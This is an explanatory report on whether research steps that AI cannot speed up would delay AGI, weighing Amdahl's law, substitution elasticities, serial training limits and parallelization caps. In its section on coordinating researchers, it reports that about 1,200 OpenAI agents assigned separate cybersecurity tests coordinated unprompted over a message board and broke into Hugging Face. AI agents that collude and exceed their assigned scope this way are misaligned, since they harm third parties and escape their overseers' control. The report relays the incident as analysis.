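# Would research steps that AI does not speed up delay AGI, and would money speed them up?

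## What is the dispute about?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. Forecasts of when it will arrive vary widely and define AGI by different levels of ability, so a date means little without its definition.

Much of the disagreement over when AGI will arrive is about AI research and development (AI R&D), the research and engineering that makes AI systems more capable or cheaper to run. The leading AI companies now use their own models for a good part of this work. If the models speed up all of it, each generation of AI should help produce the next one sooner, and AGI could be close. But some parts may hardly speed up. For example, a training run that takes three months on thousands of chips still takes three months if a model writes the code for it overnight. In this report, a blocker is a research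 step that progress toward AGI needs and that current AI speeds up little or not at all.

One side holds that research steps that AI does not speed up will make AGI arrive later than the fast forecasts suggest. The other side replies that AGI would be so valuable that companies will put money, people and computing power into any known obstacle until they overcome it.

### The stages of AI research

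An improvement to an AI system usually starts as an idea for changing the model's design, its training data or the way it learns. Researchers turn the idea into code and run an experiment, typically on a small model, to see whether the change helps. Changes that help go into a large training run, which produces a new full-size model. Researchers then evaluate that model and look for what to try next.

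*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the work in much the same way, but counts the large training run as another experiment. This report treats the run separately because it takes so long. Frontier training runs can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose 22 authors include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic.

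How much extra resources can shorten a stage depends on whether its parts can happen at the same time. If a team wants to compare two hundred settings of a training method on small models, the work is parallelizable: with enough chips, the team can run all two hundred at once and finish in the time one takes. A serial step must wait for the result of an earlier one. If a team needs to see how its last large model fails before it can design the next one, adding a second team doesn't help during the wait.

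*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held on these questions in July 2025. It describes "serial experimentation" as a feature of many fields, where even top experts "cannot just think their way through a problem" and have to try something, look at what happened and plan the next trial from there. Most research mixes serial and parallel work, with many experiments run at the same time in each round and the rounds run one after another.

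### What AI speeds up now

AI helps most with code. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in June 2026 that Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company merges into its codebase. The share was in the low single digits in early 2025. Fortune (2026), citing the same publication, reported that Anthropic's engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025. One engineer had not written a line of code in five months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

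For research as a whole, Chan, Winter and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that AI completed 26% of the company's R&D work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. OpenAI and Google give no percentage for research. OpenAI reports AI assistance in "practically all parts of the company", and Google says it uses AI, to varying degrees, in almost all work that involves code, technical design or research ideas.

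The companies report all of these figures themselves. They choose what to count and when to publish, and they benefit commercially when the figures make their products look useful. Fortune noted that Anthropic was preparing to go public when it released its own figures. Toner and colleagues say that what the public knows about automation inside the laboratories depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosure. Still, this is no reason to think the figures are false. A year before the latest ones came out, participants at the Georgetown workshop confirmed in private that heavy use of AI was real.

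The harder problem is what the numbers measure. The share of code that AI writes is weak evidence of how much sooner the next model will be ready. The 26% figure is more relevant, but it also measures work done and doesn't show what sort of work remains. If the first quarter of the research handed to AI was the easiest to hand over, the share could climb quickly for a while and then stop rising.

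The picture is thinner for the other stages:

- For ideas, Chan, Padarath and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, and in some cases beat human experts at it. Choosing between two ideas is easier than having a good one, though, and at the start of 2026 Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmark that tested AI on ideation or on setting a research direction.
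- For experiments, AI can write the code, start the job and watch for crashes. The computation itself takes as long as it takes on the chips available, unless AI also finds a more efficient way to do it.
- For large training runs, engineers lean on rules of thumb and on-the-spot interventions. AI could help with the troubleshooting, but Chan, Padarath and colleagues found little data on how well it does.
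- For evaluation, models already grade the output of other models on a massive scale, and they draw charts and pick out patterns across many runs.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says "We are not there yet" about an AI that could design and develop its own successor with no human help.

### The delay argument

The case for later dates has four premises, where X stands for some particular research step.

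1. AGI needs step X.
2. Current AI does not speed up X, or speeds it up only a little.
3. No other work can replace X.
4. X takes long.

If all four premises hold for the same X, AGI will arrive later than predicted by forecasts that assume AI speeds up all of AI R&D. It is easy to name a step that is slow or one that is indispensable, but harder to name one that is both. Even when a step seems to be both, a laboratory may have a way around it.

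Long training runs, for example, clearly satisfy the second premise in part, because the chips limit their speed. On the third premise, Chan, Winter and colleagues mention two possible ways around long runs: a company could keep improving one model after its main training instead of starting afresh, or it could make training so much more efficient that a shorter run reaches the same level of ability. They do not know how much either would help. Although they lean toward the view that automation could cause a very rapid acceleration, they concede that there is a lack of direct evidence on how much time-intensive processes would hold it back.

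The second premise may stop being true as models improve, because next year's models may do well at a step that today's cannot help with. The fastest forecasts rest mainly on the assumption that this will happen. In what Toner and colleagues call the productivity-multiplier model, AI makes research perhaps 20% more productive at first, then ten, a hundred and a thousand times more productive, and it soon learns to do each task that is hard to automate. They contrast this with a model named after Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science about how the slow part of a job limits the speed of the whole. In that model, AI automates coding and running experiments but never, say, inventing whole research programmes, and progress stays at a pace that humans can manage. New obstacles may also keep appearing as AI overcomes the old ones, so that humans remain central even while research goes fast.

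Participants at the workshop found it hard to say what evidence would settle their disagreement. For example, frontier models in mid-2025 were poor at using a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expects slow progress could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expects fast progress could blame bad software tools and predict a jump in performance as soon as better tools arrived. The two camps also disagree about each newly automated task, which the fast-progress camp takes as a sign that progress will continue and the slow-progress camp takes as a sign that the easy tasks are running out.

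### The redirection argument

The reply about money is separate from the reply that AI will get better. It would apply even if AI never helped with X at all:

1. Researchers and investors recognize X as the obstacle.
2. The reward for getting past X is large enough to move money, people and computing power to it.
3. The resources that move shorten X.

If so, the effort put into X makes up for its difficulty, and the forecast that ignored X may turn out roughly right anyway. A commenter in an online discussion of AI progress argued that if someone identifies what is plausibly the main research bottleneck, companies and investors will "raise the money to hire an army of researchers in every plausibly relevant field", from mathematics to neurobiology and philosophy. Most of the effort might be wasted, but the commenter thought this would hardly matter, because the payoff from the part that succeeds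 would be many times the size of the present world economy.

The comment mostly addresses the second premise, and is persuasive on it. It includes the first premise only as a condition, that somebody identifies the bottleneck and others believe it. It more or less assumes the third premise. An army of people helps with a search that many can carry out in parallel, but helps much less with a sequence of steps in which each must wait for the one before.

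In *How well does RL scale?*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord argued that reinforcement learning (RL) yields surprisingly little for the computing power it uses, and that this "lengthens timelines". In RL, a model makes attempts and training adjusts it toward those that scored well. A forum user named MattJ, who said he was no machine-learning researcher, replied by asking whether the better precedent was fusion power, which decades of money and talent have not delivered, or the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The Manhattan Project already had the basic science and pursued several routes to the bomb's fuel at once. MattJ thought RL looked more like the Manhattan Project, "exactly the kind of challenge that massive, concentrated incentives are historically good at solving".

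Yarrow Bouchard, who has written a series of posts sceptical of near-term AGI, rejected the comparison. She agreed that more money and more researchers are better than fewer, but said nobody knows how much of either it takes to produce a new idea, and the one needed here might take "2 years or 20 years or 200 years". She thought that hoping for new causes to turn up did not explain why a trend should continue after its known causes had run out. MattJ conceded that his analogy had been "unrigorous", but maintained that the laboratories keep their RL methods secret and that outsiders may be reasoning from incomplete data.

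Neither of them offered a measurement, so the exchange is useful mainly for showing where they disagree. Bouchard's objection seriously weakens the redirection argument as a basis for predicting a date, but it does not establish the delay argument. If nobody can say how long X will take, nobody can say that it will take long, so her objection applies to premise 4 as much as to the premise she attacked.

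The two arguments also share most of their premises. A person can accept that X is necessary, that AI does not speed it up and that nothing can replace it, and still expect money to shorten it. To answer the reply, the delay argument needs a stronger fourth premise, that X takes a long time even after the resources arrive. That will be true of only some research steps.

### Later than what?

"Blockers will delay AGI" can mean two different things, and the delay argument supports only one of them. Suppose, for example, that reaching AGI without any help from AI would take six years of work that AI can speed up threefold, followed by four years on a blocker, for a total of ten years.

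| Case | Work AI can speed up | Blocker | AGI arrives after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help from AI | 6 years | 4 years | 10 years |
| Forecast: AI speeds up everything threefold | 2 years | 1.3 years | 3.3 years |
| AI speeds up everything except the blocker | 2 years | 4 years | 6 years |
| The same, and new money halves the blocker | 2 years | 2 years | 4 years |

A blocker that AI does not speed up makes AGI later than a forecast that applies the same speed-up to every step, but not later than it would have been without AI assistance. In the example, AGI comes after six years, which is about two years and eight months later than that forecast but four years earlier than the ten years it would take without AI. Someone who reports that AI is accelerating progress towards AGI and someone who reports that blockers are delaying it may therefore be describing the same timeline.

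The table also sets a target for the redirection argument. Halving the blocker removes most of the delay but leaves eight months of it. To cancel the delay altogether, money would have to cut four years to one year and four months, the same threefold speedup that AI brought to the rest of the work. If the forecast assumed a larger speedup from AI, money would have to speed up the blocker by more as well. Real research is less tidy, because work on a blocker can begin early and run alongside the rest. In that case, the blocker delays AGI only if it is still unfinished when everything else is done.

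A blocker that AI does not speed up leaves AGI no later than it would be without AI, unless AI draws effort away from the blocker. When coding agents make one kind of experiment quick and inexpensive, a laboratory has good reason to run many more of them. The researchers and chips for those experiments may come from a slower line of work whose results nobody can score automatically. In that case, AI has slowed work on the blocker. In the example, the four years of work on the blocker would have to stretch beyond eight, at less than half the former pace, before AGI came later than it would without AI.

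## How much can one slow step hold back the whole?

Suppose again that ten years of work remain before AGI at human pace, and that AI can speed up six years of that work but not the other four. If AI makes the six years of work ten times faster, that part takes about seven months. The rest still takes four years, so AGI arrives after 4.6 years, and the work as a whole goes only about 2.2 times faster.

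### Amdahl's law

The rule behind this arithmetic carries the name of Gene Amdahl, a computer designer who argued in 1967 that extra processors do little for a program whose steps must run in order. Suppose a job takes time T, and a fraction f of that time goes to work that becomes S times faster. The faster part now takes fT/S, and the rest still takes (1 − f)T. Dividing the old time by the new time gives:

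overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/S)

As S grows, f/S shrinks towards zero, and the overall speedup approaches 1/(1 − f). In the ten-year example f is 0.6, so even an AI that did its part instantly would make the whole only 2.5 times as fast.

Most of the gain also comes early. Going from a threefold to a tenfold speedup of the six years saves 1.4 years, and going from tenfold to instantaneous saves only another seven months. Once the speedup is tenfold, cutting the blocker from four years to three would save more time than any further speedup of the other work, so a laboratory would have good reason to move people to the blocker.

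The fraction f is a share of research time, measured before AI sped anything up, so it can't be taken from Anthropic's figure of more than 80% for merged code. If writing code had taken 80% of research time, AI that wrote it instantly would make research five times faster, but coding may have taken a much smaller share.

Amdahl's law also assumes that the parts happen one after another. If work on the blocker can start today and run alongside everything else, AGI arrives when the longer part is finished. In the example, doing both parts at once would take six years without AI. An AI that made the six-year part ten times faster would cut the total to four years, but so would one that made it only 1.5 times faster, because the blocker would still take four years. Overlap makes AGI arrive earlier, but it also reduces the time AI saves from 5.4 years to two.

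### Speedups in the hundreds and thousands

Forecasts of very fast progress need f to be extremely close to 1. A well-known example is *AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025. They estimated how long people would take to reach superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task) without AI help or extra chips. Their median estimates for the separate stages add up to more than a century. They fitted this work into a few years by estimating that AI would make research about 5 times faster at an early milestone, then 25, 250 and finally 2,000 times faster.

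Amdahl's law gives the largest share of the work that could stay at human pace in each case, even if everything else took no time. The last column shows that share in hours, out of a 2,000-hour working year.

| Speedup of AI research | Most that can stay at human pace | Hours per working year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 20% | 400 |
| 25 times | 4% | 80 |
| 250 times | 0.4% | 8 |
| 2,000 times | 0.05% | 1 |

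A critic of the scenario made this objection in an online exchange soon after it appeared. He imagined AI research as 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work. If AI is no real help with ten of them, at least 1% of the work goes no faster, so research as a whole can go at most a hundred times faster. He thought AI research had plenty of candidates, such as collecting and cleaning data, managing training runs, and judging a model's output in fields without an automatic score, like business planning.

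One respondent pointed out that *AI 2027* defines a "superhuman AI researcher" as a system that can do the job of the best human researcher, faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. A system that could not do some essential research activity would not meet this definition. A system that meets it need not be better than people at every activity, because an AI that is only as good as a person but runs thirty times faster finishes in a thirtieth of the time.

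Another participant asked whether Amdahl's law might favour earlier dates, since human research may have a slow step of its own. For example, if 199 activities take people a year and one takes them a century, an AI that is half as fast at the 199 but a hundred times faster at the last one finishes in two years. The critic answered that human AI research has no such dominant step, and asked which activity it was supposed to be. That question is fair, but the delay argument also has to identify its slow step.

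In a follow-up, the critic conceded that he had misread the milestones. He had taken "AI researcher" to mean what people with that job title do, but the forecasters meant everything that goes into making better models. He no longer expected Amdahl's law to limit progress after each milestone, but thought that such broadly capable systems might take longer to build. He still found the largest multipliers hard to accept, though he said that he had no strong evidence and that his intuition could be wrong. The person who had corrected him also thought that the multipliers were too high, and that the forecasters had overestimated how long people would take without AI.

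The concession was right, but it supports the fast forecast less than it may seem to. If the milestone is defined as an AI with no serious weak points, Amdahl's law does not limit progress after the milestone, and all the difficulty lies in reaching it. If AI cannot yet do one of the ten activities, the milestone has not been reached, and people still have to do that activity at their own pace.

### When AI can do the step and when it cannot

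It therefore matters a great deal whether AI is no better than people at the blocked step or cannot do it at all. Suppose the four-year blocker consists of hard thinking, and AI matches the best humans at it but works thirty times faster. The step would then take about seven weeks. Speed is enough here, and Amdahl's law does not limit the gain because AI speeds up every part of the job. The same AI would save much less time if most of the four years were spent waiting for training runs. The critic's opponent accepted this and said that the case for slow progress after full automation would have to rest on computing power.

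If AI cannot do the slow step, using faster AI systems or more of them does not help much. The critic's example was choosing which experiment to run next, where many fast AI systems that choose badly may be worth very little. Having more systems can help somewhat when good answers are easy to recognize, because a laboratory can generate thousands of candidates, test them and keep the best. But when a choice can be judged only by running an expensive experiment, testing is the slow step.

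AI may learn to do the slow step before people finish it. In the ten-year example, suppose the slow step starts only after the rest is done, and AI learns to do it two years from now, at ten times human speed. By then people have spent 1.4 years on the step, and 2.6 years of it remain. AI finishes those in about three months, so AGI arrives in less than 2.3 years instead of 4.6. When AI learns the step affects the result far more than how fast AI does the rest, and Amdahl's law can't be used to predict when that will happen.

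### Can plentiful work replace scarce work?

Critics of Amdahl's law also reject its assumption that each unit of progress needs a fixed amount of every kind of work. In a separate online discussion, a commenter objected that companies often do a particular mix of two kinds of work only because it made sense at the old speeds. If one kind becomes much faster, they can do far more of it and need less of the other. When code takes almost no effort, for example, researchers might learn from two hundred small experiments what they used to learn from one large one. *AI 2027* similarly argues that AI could more than double the pace of research by choosing much better experiments, even if it didn't make experiments run any faster.

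Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If one input becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, a laboratory that wants the most research for its money uses σ percent more of the cheaper input relative to the other. Models of research usually combine tasks by raising the output of each to a power p, averaging the results, and raising that average to the power 1/p, where p = (σ − 1)/σ.

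The earlier cases fit into this formula. As σ approaches 0, the average approaches the smallest task output, so the slowest task determines the overall speed, as it does when the parts of a project run side by side. At σ = 0.5, p is −1 and the formula gives the harmonic mean. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, points out that this is the average in Amdahl's law. At σ = 1, the formula becomes the geometric mean, and the scarce input no longer puts an upper limit on output.

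Suppose a laboratory has split its effort equally between two kinds of work. AI then makes one of them a thousand times more plentiful, and nobody moves from one to the other. Research does not speed up if σ is near 0, but it goes about twice as fast at σ = 0.5, 8 times as fast at 0.8 and 32 times as fast at 1. The commenter's reply is therefore correct if σ is close to 1 and mostly wrong if it is 0.5. The third premise of the delay argument, that no other work can replace the blocker, amounts to a claim that σ is low for that step.

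The best general evidence favours a low σ. Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, cites his earlier study, which estimated the exponent p separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. The exponent appeared to be negative in all of them, which means σ is below 1, and was about −1 in the median field. Jones adds that a computer can invert in a minute a matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up nearly as much.

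However, the earlier study got its estimates from differences among the people on research teams, not from replacing people with machines. AI research may also differ from the median field. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing estimates of the trade-off between researchers and computing power in AI are inconclusive.

One participant in the *AI 2027* exchange guessed that the best employees of AI companies get about ten times as much out of the same computing power as the median employee. If AI surpassed the best employees by two such tenfold gaps, he reasoned, it would get a hundred times as much as they do out of the same chips. That would get around the limit on computing power, but both steps are guesses, and skill at choosing experiments may well have a ceiling that nobody has reached yet.

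### The ceiling when AI researchers are unlimited

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, calculates how much research is possible when AI can do some tasks in unlimited quantity and the rest stay human. Let L be the number of human researchers and α the share of research tasks that AI can do. With σ below 1 and endless AI labor, the automated tasks no longer hold anything back. All L researchers move to the remaining share, 1 − α, so each remaining task receives 1/(1 − α) times as much human effort as before. Putting this into the averaging formula gives a ceiling on research capacity:

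ceiling = L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

The table gives the ceiling as a multiple of L, the capacity before automation. Its last column uses the same σ as Tadepalli's own estimates.

| Share of tasks AI can do | σ near 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | about 370 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | about 130,000 |

With 90% of tasks automated, the ceiling is 10 times L as σ approaches 0 and 100 times L at σ = 0.5. So even if humans will always have to do a tenth of the research, we can't say much about its pace without a value for σ.

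These figures already assume that every human researcher moves to the remaining tasks, so redirecting researchers would not raise them further. That assumption is generous, because an engineer whose coding work has disappeared may be bad at inventing research directions. If nobody moved, the ceiling at 90% automation would be L for σ near 0, which is no gain, and 10 times L at σ = 0.5. New money raises the ceiling only by bringing in researchers from outside, and doubling the number of researchers doubles the ceiling.

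Actual capacity can stay well below the ceiling because AI researchers run on a limited stock of chips. With σ = 0.5 and 90% of tasks automated, Tadepalli's formula gives a capacity of 10 times L when the AI researchers are equivalent to nine times the human workforce, 55 times L at 99 times the workforce, and about 92 times L at 999 times. Multiplying capacity by 100 also speeds up progress by less than a factor of 100, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of one another's work. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* examines this limit.

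### What a fixed research budget buys

Jones starts from money instead of headcount. In his model, a laboratory spends a fixed budget on human work and machines, which include telescopes and centrifuges as well as AI. How much AI helps depends on the share of tasks it can do, how good it is at them, and how strongly the tasks it can't do hold back the rest. He usually sets the last at the harmonic mean, or σ = 0.5, and assumes that a third of research spending goes to things other than people, roughly the average across the economy.

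If all existing machines became infinitely productive and humans kept their present tasks, research would go 2.25 times faster. If AI could do only half of the machines' tasks, because the rest need equipment such as microscopes, research would go 1.44 times faster. Automating human tasks makes a much larger difference. With infinitely productive machines, automating 25% of human tasks gives at most a fourfold speedup, and automating 90% gives at most a 225-fold speedup. A tenfold speedup requires AI to take over about half of the human tasks, however well it does them.

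The figure of 225 is so large because two effects multiply. In the limit, only a fifteenth of the original work still costs anything, which by Amdahl's law alone makes research 15 times faster. The laboratory then spends its whole budget on that fifteenth, which makes research another 15 times faster. This second effect is a small version of the redirection argument, and it depends on the laboratory being able to hire 15 times as much of the scarce labor at the old wage. That may be reasonable for a small laboratory in a large field, but it is much less so for the leading AI companies, which compete for the same few hundred people.

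Jones thinks superintelligence could multiply progress enormously in fields where thinking is nearly all of the work, such as pure mathematics or software design, but might speed it up only modestly where experiments are a large part, as in drug development. AI research has features of both, because it involves writing software but also running experiments that take time on expensive chips. His averages cover the whole economy, so they are little help in judging which side matters more for AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, roughly the reverse of the proportion that Jones assumes.

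### Growth spurts

The same arithmetic applies to the products of research. Suppose that training a model requires two computations that each use 50 units of computing power, and that AI is good at making only the second one more efficient. A tenfold improvement in the second cuts the total from 100 units to 55, so training becomes 1.8 times as efficient. The next tenfold improvement cuts the total to 50.5, a further gain of only 9%. However much AI improves the second computation, training never becomes quite twice as efficient as it was at the start.

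Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a "growth spurt" and think AI progress will very likely have some. In their notation, A is the efficiency of the whole algorithm, A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of its two parts, and 1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂ because the resources used by the parts add up. Improving A₂ by 1% raises A by 1% multiplied by the second part's share of the total resources used. In the example, this increase is 0.5% at first, about 0.09% after A₂ has improved tenfold, and 0.01% after it has improved a hundredfold.

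A spurt can also end because the part that AI improves is already near its limit. If the low-level code on the chips already uses half of their theoretical capacity, improving it can at most double the speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as in making a finished model run faster, and less where it takes many, as in designing a new architecture.

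This makes it hard to extrapolate from recent gains. During a spurt, AI improves the algorithm, the better algorithm improves the AI, and the growth rate rises. The same would happen at the start of a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up without more people, chips or other outside inputs. The two can be told apart only once the improved part has become a small share of the cost. Still, the model overstates the stall, because it holds A₁ fixed to isolate AI's own contribution. In a real laboratory, people would keep improving A₁, and progress would slow to their pace instead of stopping.

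Cunningham and colleagues describe a related gap between narrow skills, which help to improve algorithms, and broad skills, which are useful in the wider economy. AI could become very good at optimizing algorithms while improving much more slowly at other work, for instance because data on that work is scarce. AI research would then accelerate without bringing AGI much closer, since AGI requires nearly all cognitive work. They roughly estimate that even the narrow loop, in which AI improves the algorithms used to build better AI, is not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

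### What if automation keeps spreading?

All of these ceilings are calculated with either the share of automated tasks fixed or one component fixed while another improves. If AI keeps taking over new tasks, the ceiling rises. At σ = 0.5, going from 90% automation to 95% raises Tadepalli's ceiling from 100 times L to 400 times L, and going to 97.5% raises it to 1,600 times L.

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) use this to argue that bottlenecks need not prevent explosive growth, meaning growth whose rate keeps rising. In their model, several research sectors make one another more productive, and the economy's output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. In one simulation, with full automation of software research and 5% automation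 elsewhere, the model's output becomes infinite (a singularity) within six years.

That simulation leaves out blockers, so it is not evidence against them. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues explain in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary for general readers, that their headline results assume that σ is 1 across tasks. Their finding that automating 13% of tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth rests on the same assumption. They agree that bottlenecks are important and would gradually slow growth as AI workers became plentiful relative to people. They answer the delay argument with a separate result, which is that automating new tasks fast enough can offset this slowdown.

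Tadepalli's model shows how fast AI must improve when the supply of chips and human researchers stays fixed. Each time the total research done so far doubles, the ceiling must at least double. That requires removing at least 29% of the tasks still left to humans at σ = 0.5, or half of them with σ near 0. The AI labor that a given stock of chips supplies must also at least double. Otherwise, automating more tasks only spreads the same AI labor over more of them.

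Tadepalli's central estimate has automation spreading more than three times as fast as the first condition requires, but his 95% interval runs from 0.6 to 8.2 times the required rate, so it may be too slow to meet the condition. He extrapolates from the length of the software and research tasks that AI can complete, which works well if the tasks left to humans are just longer ones. But a blocker could be a different kind of task, such as judging which research direction is worth a year of effort, and progress on longer coding tasks would then be weak evidence of when AI will learn to do it. His model also leaves out limits on computing power for experiments and training, so it covers only whether AI can replace human thinking.

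Ord argues that growth towards a singularity is harder to achieve than recent economic models like these suggest, and that the models neglect the time it takes for one AI to help make a better one. If each cycle includes a three-month training run, growth cannot become arbitrarily fast unless that run gets shorter too.

But AGI does not require a singularity. In Tadepalli's model, if humans always had to do the last 2% of research tasks, research would not reach self-sustaining acceleration, but at σ = 0.5 research capacity could still rise to 2,500 times its present level. A small remaining share that more people can speed up would probably not delay AGI by much. A slow step causes a long delay if it takes up a large share of the work during the next few years, or if moving researchers to it does not speed it up.

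## Which steps in AI research must happen in sequence?

AI research contains several sequences of serial steps, and the most rigid is inside training itself.

### Inside a training run

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts with nearly random weights and improves them through many small updates. In each update, the chips run the model on a batch of text, measure how badly it predicted that text, calculate which way to change each weight to reduce the error, and change them all slightly. The right changes depend on the current weights, so an update can't begin until the previous one has finished.

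Extra chips still shorten training up to a point, because they can process different parts of the same batch at once. A larger batch gives a more accurate estimate of which direction to move the weights, so each update can be bigger and training needs fewer of them. But even with a perfect estimate, the weights can move only a short way before the right direction changes. The critical batch size is roughly the size beyond which larger batches barely reduce the number of updates.

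In 2018, researchers at OpenAI proposed a simple formula for this. Let S be the number of updates that training would need with perfectly accurate estimates, B the batch size and C the critical batch size. Then:

updates needed = S × (1 + C/B)

At the critical batch size, training takes 2S updates. With ten times as many chips and batches ten times as large, it takes 1.1S updates, so the run is 45% shorter but processes 5.5 times as much text. Even unlimited chips would only halve the run time at the critical batch size. Well below that size, doubling both the number of chips and the batch size nearly halves the run time at little extra cost.

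A new model design can remove the need to work in sequence. Recurrent networks, an older type of language model, read a text one word at a time, so training had to go through the words in order too. Partly for that reason, developers replaced them with transformers, which process all the words of a training text at once. However, *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2026) argues that some problems, including physical simulations and mathematical reasoning, need a series of steps that each depend on earlier ones, and that extra parallel hardware can't efficiently replace those steps. It also argues that today's highly parallel designs face fundamental limits on such problems. These arguments concern what a finished model can compute, so they don't establish how few updates training could need.

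### Why large runs last months

The sequence of updates sets a minimum length for a training run, but companies also choose the length for economic reasons. A company with a fixed stock of chips can get a more capable model by training on them for longer. Epoch AI estimates that the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, doubling roughly every two years.

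Chips and training methods keep improving, so if a training run would exceed a certain length, a company could get a better model by the same date by starting later with newer chips and methods. Epoch AI puts that limit at about nine months and expects frontier runs to reach it around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. After that, developers would have to add chips faster or accept slower growth in training computation.

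Runs grew longer even though training became far more efficient. Chan, Winter and colleagues use an estimate that better software alone halves the computation needed for a given level of ability about every four and a half months. At that rate, a run that takes 90 days today would take about two weeks a year from now to reach the same ability. Companies have evidently preferred to use such savings to train more capable models. A laboratory in a hurry could use them to shorten its runs instead, so today's three-month runs are not a good measure of how short a run could be.

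The delay also depends on how many large runs have to follow one another before AGI. If each takes six months, including preparation and testing, four more would take two years and twenty would take ten. The number of runs is unknown, and it affects the delay more than whether the run itself lasts three months or four.

### Waiting for results

Experiments form longer sequences than training updates do. Phil Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, gives the example of a robot factory in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). No matter how many of today's engineers join the team, the factory will not be twice as productive ten minutes later, because they have to find possible improvements, build them and test them, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them run many tests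 at once, so better tools can remove some of the waiting.

Some questions in AI research don't arise until an earlier step has succeeded. For example, nobody could study how a model goes wrong during eight hours of unsupervised work until a model could work that long.

Researchers cannot try everything at once, so they have to use early results to decide where to look next. Trammell considers a model with 10 trillion weights, each of which can take only two values. It has 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible settings, far too many to store, let alone test.

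*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) offers a simple model of this. A project consists of many decisions, and a person has to make the ones where the AI can't predict the right choice. If a project has 1,000 decisions and 10% are of this kind, a person has to make 100. Better AI might cut that to 50, but a project twice as large would still need twice as much human effort. If these decisions also depend on one another, faster thinking would get them done sooner, but adding more agents would not.

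In Liang's simulations, human effort grows in proportion to the size of the project, but the model's assumptions already imply that result. Liang acknowledges this and identifies the most likely way for the model to fail, which is AI that learns while it works on a task. The model helps identify what would have to be true for insight to be a blocker, but it isn't evidence that insight is one.

### Coordinating many researchers

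Research can also slow down because people can't divide the work well. Two teams that run the same experiment produce one result between them, and anyone who joins a project late needs time to catch up.

AI systems that do research avoid some of this trouble. New copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of education, and can read one another's code and experiment logs. Trammell therefore expects that when AI takes over research from people, there will be a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

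In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were meant to complete cybersecurity tests separately. Without being asked, they coordinated over a makeshift message board and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, as Chan, Winter and colleagues recount. This is some evidence that agents can share findings at that scale, but it is weak evidence about research, and there is no smaller group to compare them with.

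### Trammell's cap on research input

AI could do the work of far more researchers than the thousands that frontier companies now employ. Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day. In tests on AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million, if an AI of expert ability costs no more to run than today's models.

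Standard growth models assume that every doubling of this workforce speeds up progress by the same proportion, however large it already is. Trammell finds that implausible and adds a cap:

effective research input = the smaller of raw research input and parallelization technology

Raw research input includes researchers and computing power. Parallelization technology is whatever lets a laboratory divide work, do the parts at the same time, coordinate them and combine the results. Trammell's example is Anthropic's system for running teams of AI agents on one project. In this model, a laboratory whose tools can make use of at most 10,000 researchers gains nothing by expanding from 10,000 to 20 million until the tools improve.

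What happens after AI can do all of AI research depends on how quickly the cap rises. Trammell gives three possibilities:

- Parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research input grows. The cap then makes no difference, and the standard result holds.
- It improves more slowly than research input but faster than the technological frontier. Progress still accelerates, but less sharply.
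- It improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth. Automation may then make progress faster, but the growth rate does not keep rising.

To see how sensitive the outcome is, we can put this cap into the equation that Chan, Winter and colleagues use for AI progress:

growth rate of A = constant × E^λ / A^β

A is the efficiency of AI software and E is effective research input. The exponent λ measures how strongly progress responds to more research done at the same time, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. They take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 from estimates for three subfields of AI. They assume that the first doubling of A takes four and a half months and that raw research input doubles whenever A does. The table adds the assumption that the cap applies from the start.

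| Rise in the cap each time A doubles | Next doubling of A takes | Progress is ten times faster after |
|---|---|---|
| 100% or more | 24% less time | 17 months |
| 80% | 12% less time | 35 months |
| 65% | about the same time | never |
| 50% | 14% more time | never |

If parallelization technology falls modestly short, the wait doubles, and if it falls slightly shorter, the acceleration doesn't happen. The exact number of months is not very reliable. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to believe given that researchers duplicate one another's work. Chan, Winter and colleagues also warn that economists have tested such equations only against growth of a few percent a year.

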